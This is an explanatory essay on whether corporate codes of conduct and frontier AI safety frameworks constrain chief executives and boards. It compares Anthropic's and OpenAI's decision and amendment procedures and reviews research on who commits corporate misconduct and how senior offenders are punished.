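# Whether corporate codes constrain company leadership or only rank-and-file employees

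## Policing employees and binding the firm: the difference

A code of conduct is a company's written rules for how its people behave, usually covering matters such as bribes, gifts, conflicts of interest and the use of company property. Some companies call theirs a code of ethics, a credo or a statement of business principles. Since 2023, companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have also published safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if its own AI models become dangerous. A code mostly tells employees what they may not do, while a safety framework is a promise about the conduct of the whole company. The people who have to keep that promise are largely the company leaders who wrote it. Researchers have studied codes for decades, but whether their findings help anyone judge a safety framework depends on how similar the two are in whom they bind and who enforces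 them.

Definitions of codes vary, and Kaptein and Schwartz (2008) complained in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* that many studies offer none. They define a code as a distinct, formal document that a company develops for itself, that covers several issues, and that guides at least its managers and employees. This excludes a policy on private internet use, which is too narrow, and unwritten norms, however widely shared. They mention the board of directors separately, saying that it should approve the code as the company's highest authority.

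A compliance program is the training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline a company uses to enforce its code and the law. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) describes the usual parts, including anonymous hotlines, committees that interpret the code, and bonuses or penalties tied to ethical conduct. American companies have a financial reason to maintain a program, because federal judges sentencing a convicted company count an effective one in its favor under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). The guidelines define such a program mainly in terms of crime, as one "designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct", though they also expect it to encourage ethical conduct more generally.

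A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards against theft and misuse of the model. A common example is the ability to help someone with modest technical training make a biological weapon. Nine of the twelve companies also set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

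Halting a release is a strategic decision, meaning a choice about the company's direction by people with the authority to make it. In a typical company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. The chief executive runs the company daily and prepares much of what the board later approves. Senior officers, such as the heads of finance or research, make decisions within their own fields and answer to the chief executive. This division is less clear in practice, because chief executives often sit on the board and a founder who holds most of the votes may choose the directors who supervise him. Perhaps for that reason, the U.S. Sentencing Commission defines "high-level personnel" more by power than by title, as people with substantial control over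 the organization or a substantial part in making its policy. The term includes directors, executive officers, heads of major units and large owners. Plant managers and sales managers fall into a wider class of people who exercise real discretion on the company's behalf.

### Wrongdoing against the employer and for it

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland coined the term white-collar crime in 1939. He meant crime that respectable, high-status people commit in the course of their work, according to *Crime* (2001) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences. Because this definition classifies offenses by the offender's status, it groups a banker who embezzles from his bank with one who fixes prices on its behalf, although the bank would want to catch the embezzler and may accept the price-fixing.

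In 1973, Marshall Clinard and Richard Quinney distinguished occupational crime, which benefits an individual at the employer's expense, from corporate crime, which benefits the organization, whatever the individual gains. Susan Shapiro, in her 1980 literature review in the National Institute of Justice's *White Collar Crime*, described this as a test of *cui bono*, or who gains. Herbert Edelhertz had drawn a similar line in 1970 between abuses of trust and business crimes. He listed expense-account fraud as an abuse of trust. Bribery appears on both lists, since an employee who takes a kickback betrays his employer, while a company that bribes another firm's buyer advances its own business. *You Can't Afford a Conscience in Business* repeats the criminologist Steven Box's definition of corporate crime as crime for the organization and not against it.

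Much wrongdoing breaks a company's rules without being a crime, so it helps to have terms that cover more than crime. Misconduct against the firm, such as theft, harms the company and benefits the wrongdoer. Misconduct for the firm benefits the company at others' expense, at least at first. A bribe that wins a contract this year may bring a ruinous fine in five years. Shapiro pointed out that the criminologists' test does not specify whether intended or actual benefit should count.

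Rank does not determine whether people steal from the firm or break the law on its behalf. Brandt notes in *Occupational Crime* that managers and chief executives can steal far more than a cashier can. Rank does change the form an offense takes. John Meyer, whose 1972 classification Shapiro summarizes, thought that workers at the bottom offend by going along with others, middle managers by coordinating, and those at the top by making policy.

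Management researchers reached a similar point by asking about motive. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied "unethical pro-organizational behavior", meaning unethical acts by which employees may benefit their employer. A BYU Marriott School of Management news release, *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love*, gives Bingham's examples of lying to placate customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents. *Pitfalls of Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Kitai, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2011 definition under which the employee must intend to help the organization or its members, including leaders, and the act must violate "core societal values, mores, laws, or standards of proper conduct". An act can therefore qualify even if it is legal or fails to help the organization.

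The theory behind the definition, proposed by Umphress and Bingham (2011) in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, is that people who identify with their employer, or feel it has treated them well, may overlook the moral side of what they do for it. If that is right, enforcing a code can mean acting against one of the company's most loyal people, who may expect thanks from the boss.

### A promise that the company itself breaks

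Neither idea quite covers the case that matters most for safety frameworks. Suppose a company promises to hold back a product until a certain safeguard is in place, and its board, acting within its powers, then votes to release the product without it. Nobody has stolen from the company, so this is not occupational crime. If no law forbids the release, it is not corporate crime either, even if the company profits. Unethical pro-organizational behavior comes closer, since breaking a public promise arguably violates standards of proper conduct. But that concept describes an employee who oversteps on the company's behalf, and a board voting within its authority has not overstepped in that sense.

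A board can often avoid breaking a company rule by waiving or amending it. A waiver exempts a named person from a rule that otherwise stays in force. Schell-Busey recalls that Enron's directors waived parts of the company's code of ethics so that its finance chief could profit from deals with the company. An amendment changes the rule itself, so the same act is no longer a breach. For example, an AI company's board could amend its safety framework one day and the next day release a model that the old version would have barred. It is reasonable to allow amendments because knowledge of AI risks changes quickly, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether an update reflects new knowledge or a competitor's launch date.

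An open vote by the board also differs from decoupling, the researchers' term for adopting a policy for show while daily practice goes on as before. Decoupling requires no decision, and company leaders may not know it is happening, whereas the board makes its decision knowingly.

Ordinary enforcement has little to offer here, because it assumes that the offender has a superior who wants the rule kept. When a colleague reports a salesperson to the hotline, for example, an investigator compares the salesperson's claims with receipts, and the sales manager imposes a penalty. If the manager does nothing, someone higher up can ask why. The U.S. Sentencing Commission expects this arrangement to continue up to the board. The people who run the compliance program are to report to senior management and, where appropriate, to the board. They are also to have direct access to the board, which is to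 exercise "reasonable oversight", but the company has no one above the board to whom they could report.

People outside the firm can also constrain the board. Shareholders can replace directors, though they may profit from the decision in question. Courts can enforce some duties, including the oversight duty under Delaware corporate law. This duty requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks and to act on its warnings, but a lawful release may not raise any legal risk. Directors may also keep a promise because they believe in it, or because they made it to limit their own choices. This is a serious possibility, but in that case the board is restrained by its own resolve, which a hotline does not strengthen.

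### Four questions and four cases

A finding about codes is more likely to apply to safety frameworks if the people studied were in the same position as the people a framework binds. Four questions help compare the two positions. The "bound person" in these questions may also be a body, such as a board.

- Does someone above the bound person want the rule kept?
- Does a breach hurt or help the firm?
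- Can the bound person change the rule?
- Can others see a breach?

The table gives answers for four typical cases.

| Case | Superior who wants the rule kept? | Effect of a breach on the firm | Can the bound person change the rule? | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salesperson pads expenses | Yes | Hurts | No | Yes, by checking receipts |
| A regional manager pays a bribe | Officially yes, in practice not always | Helps at first | No | With difficulty |
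| A chief executive hides a relationship with a subordinate | Yes, if the board is independent | Hurts | Not alone | Colleagues may notice |
| A board votes to release a model before a promised safeguard is ready | Nobody inside the company | Helps at first | Yes | They see the release, but perhaps not the missing safeguard |

When a salesperson pads expenses, it costs the company money, so nearly everyone above the salesperson wants it stopped. The salesperson cannot rewrite the expense policy, and every false claim leaves a paper record. This is the easiest kind of violation for codes and compliance programs to handle. But superiors do not always want it stopped. Shapiro mentions employees who pad expense accounts partly to feed a company slush fund, and a boss who needs that fund no longer wants honest receipts.

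The company has reasons both to prevent the bribe and to tolerate it. Headquarters forbids bribery and has good reason to mean it, since in the United States a corporation is criminally liable for federal crimes that its employees commit in its interest (Doyle 2013, *Corporate Criminal Liability*). But headquarters also sets the sales targets and books the revenue, so it may prefer not to ask how employees won a difficult contract. Shapiro uses the sociologist Jack Katz's phrase "concerted ignorance" for the delegation and vagueness that prevent anyone from establishing who knew. Both parties to the bribe also hide it, so the manager may be unsure what the superiors really want, and an outside investigator may never find out.

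The chief executive's relationship is the case most likely to mislead because it involves the company's most powerful employee, but it is closer in structure to the padded expenses. The company gains nothing from the secret and may face a lawsuit or complaints of favoritism. The board stands above the chief executive, has approved the code, and can dismiss him or her for breaking it. Detection is possible, though harder than with a false receipt, since a colleague would have to accuse the head of the company. If the board does dismiss the chief executive, that is real evidence that a code can be enforced against someone very senior, but not that it can stop a decision the chief executive and the board both favor.

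That is the situation in the vote on the AI model. The release brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its competitors. The directors can amend the framework before they vote, and no one inside the company can overrule them. Customers can see that the model is on sale, but they mostly have to learn from the company whether the safeguard was ready.

In this last case, releasing the model in breach of the framework may be illegal where California's Senate Bill 53 applies. The law, which METR quotes, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their most advanced models. The state then partly fills the role of the superior that the board lacks. How much this restrains the board depends on how specific the company's written commitments are and how freely it may change them.

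## What codes and safety frameworks say about executives and boards

On paper, a code of conduct usually binds the chief executive and directors as well as the staff. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require listed companies to adopt a code that covers directors, officers and employees. Only the board can grant a waiver to a director or executive officer, though the New York Stock Exchange also allows a board committee to do so, and the company must disclose the waiver. But a code can bind a chief executive and still contain nothing about the decisions a chief executive makes. Several researchers have counted the subjects that codes cover.

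### Subjects that codes cover and leave out

Donald Cressey and Charles Moore read 119 corporate codes for *Managerial Values and Corporate Codes of Ethics* (1983) and found that the codes gave more attention to misconduct against the firm, such as conflicts of interest, than to misconduct on its behalf. In *Codes of Ethics* (1987), M. Cash Mathews found much the same pattern in 202 codes from large American companies. Only about one in ten mentioned product safety, and not many more mentioned the environment. *The Content and Focus of Canadian Corporate Codes of Ethics* (1992), by Lefebvre and Singh, described a similar emphasis on protecting the firm in 75 codes.

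Political contributions and relations with the government are exceptions to this pattern. More than four in five of the codes in Mathews's sample covered each subject, though an employee who breaks these rules is often trying to help the company. American companies had gone through a wave of scandals over secret political payments and foreign bribes in the 1970s, which is probably why they wrote rules on these subjects and mostly left out product safety. The two American counts predate the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which took effect in 1991 and may have changed what codes cover. Counting subjects also gives one sentence on bribery the same weight as ten pages. The studies are decent evidence of what managers in the 1980s wanted in writing, but weaker evidence about codes now.

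A later sample suggests that regulation has come to shape much of the wording. Lori Holder-Webb and Jeffrey Cohen compared the codes of 75 US firms in *The Cut and Paste Society* (2012) and found that they had converged on the same subjects and much the same boilerplate. The language was firmer on financial reporting, where Congress had pressed companies to write rules. These rules are aimed at senior people, who produce the financial reports, and they prohibit misconduct on the company's behalf, since false reports usually make the company look better than it is.

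Even this rule covers how executives report on the business and leaves them to decide how to run it. A code may forbid directors from trading shares on confidential news of a merger, but the board still decides whether to merge.

### Who decides on a release

Safety frameworks address strategic decisions that codes do not cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is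 adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

The board normally becomes involved after the two officers have made their decision. The officers send it to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect most of the board, but neither has to approve it. The company also does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

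A developer may reason that its model adds little danger because competitors offer similar models anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and when it "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because competition is probably the pressure most likely to distort an executive's judgment. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. Executives who preferred not to ask the board could also rely on other arguments in the report.

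OpenAI's chief executive has more discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and may reject its recommendations. It may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". This gives the board real authority over the chief executive, but only if directors learn of a decision in time and want to overturn it.

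Under its framework, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability, for example one that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, and the chief executive's powers include "accepting any residual risks", so the chief executive decides both whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to release the model.

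OpenAI may also lower the level of safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not need its board's agreement beforehand.

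Both allowances relax a standard for the whole company in response to something a competitor did. They differ from a waiver under a code of conduct, which might let a named director keep a stake in one of the company's suppliers.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company revised that September, a model that has reached a critical level of capability may go on general release only after a suitable governance body finds the case for its safety adequate. The framework lists several internal councils that may approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, but it does not specify which of them has the final say or whether an executive can overrule them.

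### Who may change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive cannot change the policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The policy doesn't let the trustees veto an amendment, but their views may carry weight with the board because they elect most of the directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so outsiders can see what changed but may have no time to object beforehand.

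At OpenAI, an amendment goes through the same procedure as a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The framework does not require a board vote, though the board keeps its general power to reverse decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, needs the board's approval before changing the rule, but neither company's board faces such a check itself.

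OpenAI has had reason to use this procedure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the two levels in the 2025 text. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that threshold. The 2025 text requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls for that level. Because OpenAI writes those specifications, it can end the halt without amending the framework.

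All of this was public. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal account of the February 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Readers still got the impression that the policy amounted to "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The ropes held because the sailors had orders to ignore him until the danger had passed, and neither company's framework gives anyone a similar order to ignore its leaders.

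Since the rewrite, Anthropic has also made fewer firm commitments. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. The goals in its safety roadmap "are not hard commitments". Anthropic does promise to delay development where necessary if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. But this promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, it also promises to match them and to delay until it can. Both promises depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic may be unable to establish, as the policy acknowledges.

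Many of the remaining unconditional commitments are procedural. For example, Anthropic has to publish the reports and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. It is easier to notice when executives break rules like these than when they break a vague promise of safety. But a company can follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

### What follows a breach

Under a typical code, employees who break the rules face discipline, up to dismissal. The frameworks are less specific. When a report of noncompliance proves correct, Anthropic will "take appropriate and proportional corrective action", and OpenAI's framework contains the same phrase. One company may well have borrowed from the other, since OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. The shared wording is a small example of the convergence that Holder-Webb and Cohen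 found in codes. Neither framework lists penalties or requires the company to withdraw a model it released in breach of the rules.

Anthropic has more duties to disclose a breach. Its board receives a quarterly update on reports of possible violations, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. Public disclosure is optional. Staff reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. The policy has no equivalent requirement for reports about the chief executive, though a separate document describes the company's reporting channels more fully.

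About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the chief executive approved a Risk Report in the proper way without judging whether the approval was wise.

A company may also loosen a rule after breaching it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months. The company argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer tests, but it could also change its own deadline, which a salesperson who files expenses late cannot do.

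Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic addresses the law in compliance frameworks separate from its voluntary one, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for its obligations in California and the European Union. A company might therefore break a promise in its voluntary framework without violating the one that the state enforces.

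### Controls on the chief executive

One clause in Anthropic's policy treats the chief executive as a possible wrongdoer. It is one of the policy's industry-wide recommendations and applies at the capability threshold for automated research. A developer reaches this threshold when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

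Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point have a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. This will probably require internal rules on how the models are used. It will also require compartments, controls or monitoring to stop people, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around those rules. The policy does not explain why it names the chief executive. One likely reason is that an executive with a workforce of AI researchers would no longer need human employees to cooperate, and those employees might refuse an order or report it.

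Anthropic's plan for itself at the same threshold is more limited. The company will keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, "concerning behavior by insiders" and training that departs from the published principles for its models. At least one outside expert will review its reports on this monitoring. Insiders presumably include the chief executive, but the plan does not mention the position or specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive and what that person could do about it.

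The company's plan overlaps with the recommendation, which allows for monitoring as well as stricter controls. But the recommended measures are meant to restrict what the chief executive can do, while the plan is mainly meant to monitor it. Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but does not guarantee that it can make AI this advanced safe on its own.

A developer that adopted the recommendation in full would have protection against a chief executive who secretly misuses its models. That case is closer to the hidden relationship than to the vote on the release, because the board would have good reason to want the rule kept and the chief executive would have to break it without the board's knowledge. Controls on internal use would not stop a chief executive and board who openly agreed to release a model too early.

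### Scores for twelve frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI at least make clear who has the final decision. Many other developers do not, according to Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who scored twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. For each framework and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

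Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This was 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that governance can draw on precedents in other industries, while parts of risk analysis for AI are still being developed. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new science.

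Few of the twelve companies had written a dedicated executive risk officer or internal audit into their frameworks. The median score for the risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

These percentages partly measure companies against SaferAI's own idea of good practice, because one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier proposal on which the criteria are based. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. A company can earn credit for a risk officer who cannot stop the chief executive. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer shares the final decision with the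 chief executive, which is more than an advisory role but not clearly a veto.

Reading these documents cannot show whether anyone obeys them. A company may ignore a detailed framework or be cautious in practice under a vague one. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. Anthropic's Risk Reports give some information about its conduct, but GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports and the roadmap "still largely rely on self-reporting". Even so, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow.

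### Codes and frameworks side by side

The table compares a typical code at a listed American company with the two frameworks that are most explicit about who decides.

| | Typical code of conduct | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mainly governs | The conduct of individuals | The company's development and release of models | The company's development and release of models |
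| Who makes the main decision | The board, on waivers for directors and executive officers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, on Risk Reports and the plans that follow | The chief executive or a designee, on releases; the board may reverse the decision |
| Who gives advice | Usually lawyers or compliance staff | Staff experts; the Trust on amendments | The Safety Advisory Group, though the chief executive may decide without it |
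| Who may amend it | Usually the board | The board, on a proposal from the two officers | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision |
| Allowance for competitors' conduct | Usually none | Yes, if the board and the Trust approve | Yes, if the company acknowledges it publicly and keeps stronger safeguards than the competitor |
| What follows a breach | Discipline, up to dismissal | Investigation, "proportional" correction and reports to the board | Investigation and "proportional" correction |

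## Who commits corporate misconduct and who is punished

A corporate code shows whom it binds, but researchers need other evidence to learn who breaks it. They study cases that regulators, prosecutors and company investigators have closed, since the files usually give the offender's rank. These cases are an incomplete guide to how leaders behave because they omit misconduct that went unnoticed.

### Accounting fraud, bribery and theft

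Most accounting fraud cases involve top executives. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined the accounting enforcement releases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, issued from 1998 to 2007. COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations, commissioned the study, which identified 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraud. The SEC named individuals in 342 of these cases, and in 305 of those (89%) it named the chief executive, the finance chief or both. The figure was 83% in COSO's earlier study, which covered 1987 to 1997. The share of cases involving finance chiefs rose from 43% to 65%, while the share involving chief executives stayed at 72%. Lower-level staff appeared in only 23% of the later cases.

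Being named in one of these releases does not establish guilt. Some of the people named faced lesser charges than fraud, and most neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. Criminal prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof. Among 311 of the companies, prosecutors had indicted the chief executive at 21% and the finance chief at 17% by about two years after the SEC's last release. Courts convicted 64% of the indicted chief executives and 75% of the indicted finance chiefs.

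Much of this misconduct was meant to benefit the firm, at least at first. The SEC most often said that executives wanted to meet earnings forecasts, hide the company's decline, raise the share price or attract new financing. Some also wanted bonuses, and executives who own shares gain when the share price rises, so the company's interest and their own are hard to separate. Any benefit to the company was usually short-lived. By the end of the follow-up, 28% of the fraud companies had gone bankrupt or otherwise failed, compared with 13% of similar companies without a known fraud.

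Chief executives appear much less often in foreign bribery cases. The OECD (2014), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, analyzed 427 cases that 17 countries had concluded since its anti-bribery convention took effect in 1999. Managers had paid, authorized or known about the bribe in 41% of cases, and the chief executive in 12%. The OECD adds the two figures and concludes that the "rogue employee" is a myth. That seems fair, though a manager may work several levels below the board. The percentages are also rough, because the OECD counted each punished person or company as a separate case, so a single scheme could appear several times.

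The gap between 72% and 12% probably has to do with how people commit the two offenses. The chief executive and finance chief are responsible for the company's accounts, so it is difficult to falsify the accounts for long without involving one of them. A bribe can be arranged far from headquarters, and in three-quarters of the OECD's cases it went through an intermediary, such as a local sales agent or a subsidiary. The companies in the accounting-fraud cases were also fairly small. Half had revenues below about $72 million, and the chief executive of a company that size is likely to know most of what goes on.

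People at every rank steal from their employers. The newest figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The report uses 2,402 usable replies from investigators, who each described the largest case of fraud against an employer they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025.

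| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median duration | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Employer dismissed the offender | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Employer imposed no punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Owners and executives make up a small part of most workforces, so 16% of cases is a large share. But the survey may overstate their share, because it asked for each investigator's largest case and executives have access to more money. Their frauds also lasted almost three times as long as those of ordinary employees. These findings fit Brandt's point that managers can steal far more than a cashier can. They are little help in assessing misconduct on the firm's behalf, such as bribing a customer to win business, because it is not fraud against the employer and most cases therefore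 fall outside the survey.

### Cases that never enter the records

Many companies that discover an offense keep it to themselves. In the ACFE's survey, employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, the lowest share in the last ten editions. Of those that did not, 35% feared bad publicity. About a third of the OECD's foreign bribery cases began when the defendants, whether companies or individuals, reported the offense, and only 2% began with whistleblowers. A chief executive who approved a bribe has a reason not to report it, so the OECD's figure of 12% for cases involving chief executives may well be too low.

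The 89% figure for accounting fraud covers only cases the SEC chose to pursue, so it may overstate how often company leaders are involved. Beasley and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC may pursue top executives more often than their subordinates. The agency has limited resources and may favor cases it expects to win. A regulator that wants to deter other companies also has good reason to make an example of a chief executive, even when lower-level employees helped.

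A more serious gap is that leaders can bear much of the responsibility for a disaster without having committed a crime. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell 2017) argues that this is common in very large companies. The explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010 killed eleven people. Prosecutors charged two BP employees with manslaughter for failing to raise the alarm as the well became unstable, and a third with obstructing the investigation. None was a top executive, yet Buell traces the disaster partly to BP's pursuit of larger and deeper oil deposits without enough attention to preventing accidents.

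He finds the same problem at General Motors, where a faulty ignition switch appears to have killed 124 people over several years. One engineer had corrected the design without documenting the change, which kept the company's investigators from finding the cause. Senior managers ran an organization in which no one thought to alert the top executives, but poor management is not a crime. At JP Morgan, traders hid losses that reached nearly $1 billion. Their superiors had approved a bonus system that encouraged large risks, but apparently did not know the traders were hiding losses.

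Criminal liability usually requires a specific act and some knowledge of the wrongdoing. Leaders of big organizations mostly set priorities, budgets and targets, and they may never hear what their subordinates did to meet them. Enforcement records are therefore especially poor evidence about strategic decisions. The record of BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster, for example, makes it look like the failure of a few people on or near the rig.

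### Lighter punishment for senior offenders

Companies often promise to treat offenders alike. The Dutch bank ING declared zero tolerance of bribery "regardless of the identity or position" of those involved. Healy and Serafeim (2016), in *Who Pays for White-Collar Crime?*, tested such promises using the accounting firm PwC's anonymous 2011 survey of its clients. Of 3,877 companies, 1,303 had detected an economic crime in the previous year. Each described its most serious case, including the main offender's rank and punishment. The study used the 667 cases with complete data in which the main offender was an employee. Senior executives made up 18% of these offenders, and the rest were split almost equally between middle managers and junior staff.

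The survey's main advantage is that it includes crimes the public never heard about. Only 17% of the companies had informed a regulator. Those companies dismissed the offender in 87% of cases, and the others did so in 76%. In an earlier study of people whom US authorities had identified as responsible for financial misconduct, 93% lost their jobs. Figures from public cases therefore make companies look somewhat stricter than they are, although the crimes that reach regulators may also be worse.

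Healy and Serafeim scored each case zero if the company did nothing, one if it dismissed the offender or took legal action, and two if it did both. They then compared offenders of different rank, allowing for factors such as company size, industry, region and the cost of the crime. The odds of a harsher punishment were about 45% lower for senior executives than for junior staff. Middle managers were not clearly punished more lightly. The ACFE found a similar pattern fourteen years later, though its top category includes owners, whom a company may be unable to dismiss in practice.

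This leniency has two plausible explanations. A senior executive may be expensive to replace, and a public scandal at that level could drive away customers. If so, a mild punishment may serve the shareholders. Alternatively, the people who decide the punishment may be protecting a friend, or protecting themselves because they hired or supervised the offender. The researchers looked for situations in which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

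Among men, the estimated chance of escaping punishment rose from 7% for junior staff to 18% for senior executives, while among women it fell from 10% to 7%. Women are more often outside the informal networks of male executives, so this difference supports the idea that personal ties protect senior men. However, only 16% of the senior offenders were women, about twenty people, which is too few to settle the question.

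The other test compared companies by the number of crimes they had detected that year. When crime is widespread, a company's leaders should want to make an example of a guilty executive, unless they fear for their own positions. Companies that had detected more than 100 crimes were especially lenient toward senior offenders and especially harsh toward junior ones. Healy and Serafeim take this as a sign of self-interest among leaders. But a retailer with 100,000 employees will catch many thieves every year however honest its leaders are, and the researchers grouped together all companies with more than 5,000 employees when they measured size.

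They also expected companies to be more forgiving of crimes committed for the firm than of theft. The results support this only weakly. Punishments were harsher at companies that had detected theft and similar offenses, and lighter at those that had detected industrial espionage, which an offender can present as a service to the company. Detecting bribery made no clear difference to punishment, although bribery is the standard example of misconduct for the firm. The survey recorded which kinds of crime a company had found during the year, but not which kind the punished person had committed.

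A regulator's involvement may matter more. When companies had reported the crime, senior men and senior women received similar punishments, and few of the factors analyzed had a measurable effect. Perhaps executives have less freedom to protect a colleague when an outsider is watching. But companies that report crimes may also be stricter to begin with. There were only about 113 such cases, so a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

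### Colleagues who owe the chief executive their jobs

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely, and less likely to be detected, when the chief executive had appointed more of the company's other top executives and directors. These chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs if a fraud came to light. In an earlier version of the study, which used a sample of publicly traded companies from 1996 to 2006, the probability of dismissal after a fraud was 30% lower when the chief executive had appointed all four of the other top executives than when the chief executive had appointed none of them (CPA Practice Advisor, 2013).

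*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015) reports that ties through education, social organizations or previous jobs had no significant effect. This suggests that whether executives know each other matters less than whether one owes their career to the other. It may also explain a puzzling result in the COSO study, in which Beasley and colleagues compared the boards of fraud companies with those of similar companies. For frauds that began between 2001 and 2004, they found few meaningful differences in the number of outside directors or in how audit committees were set up. A board can look independent by these measures even if the chief executive chose most of its members.

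The study by Khanna and colleagues does not prove that these appointments cause fraud. A chief executive who already intends to commit fraud may seek out compliant colleagues. The finding about detection is also less certain than the one about dismissal, because nobody can count undetected frauds directly and any estimate of their number depends on statistical assumptions.

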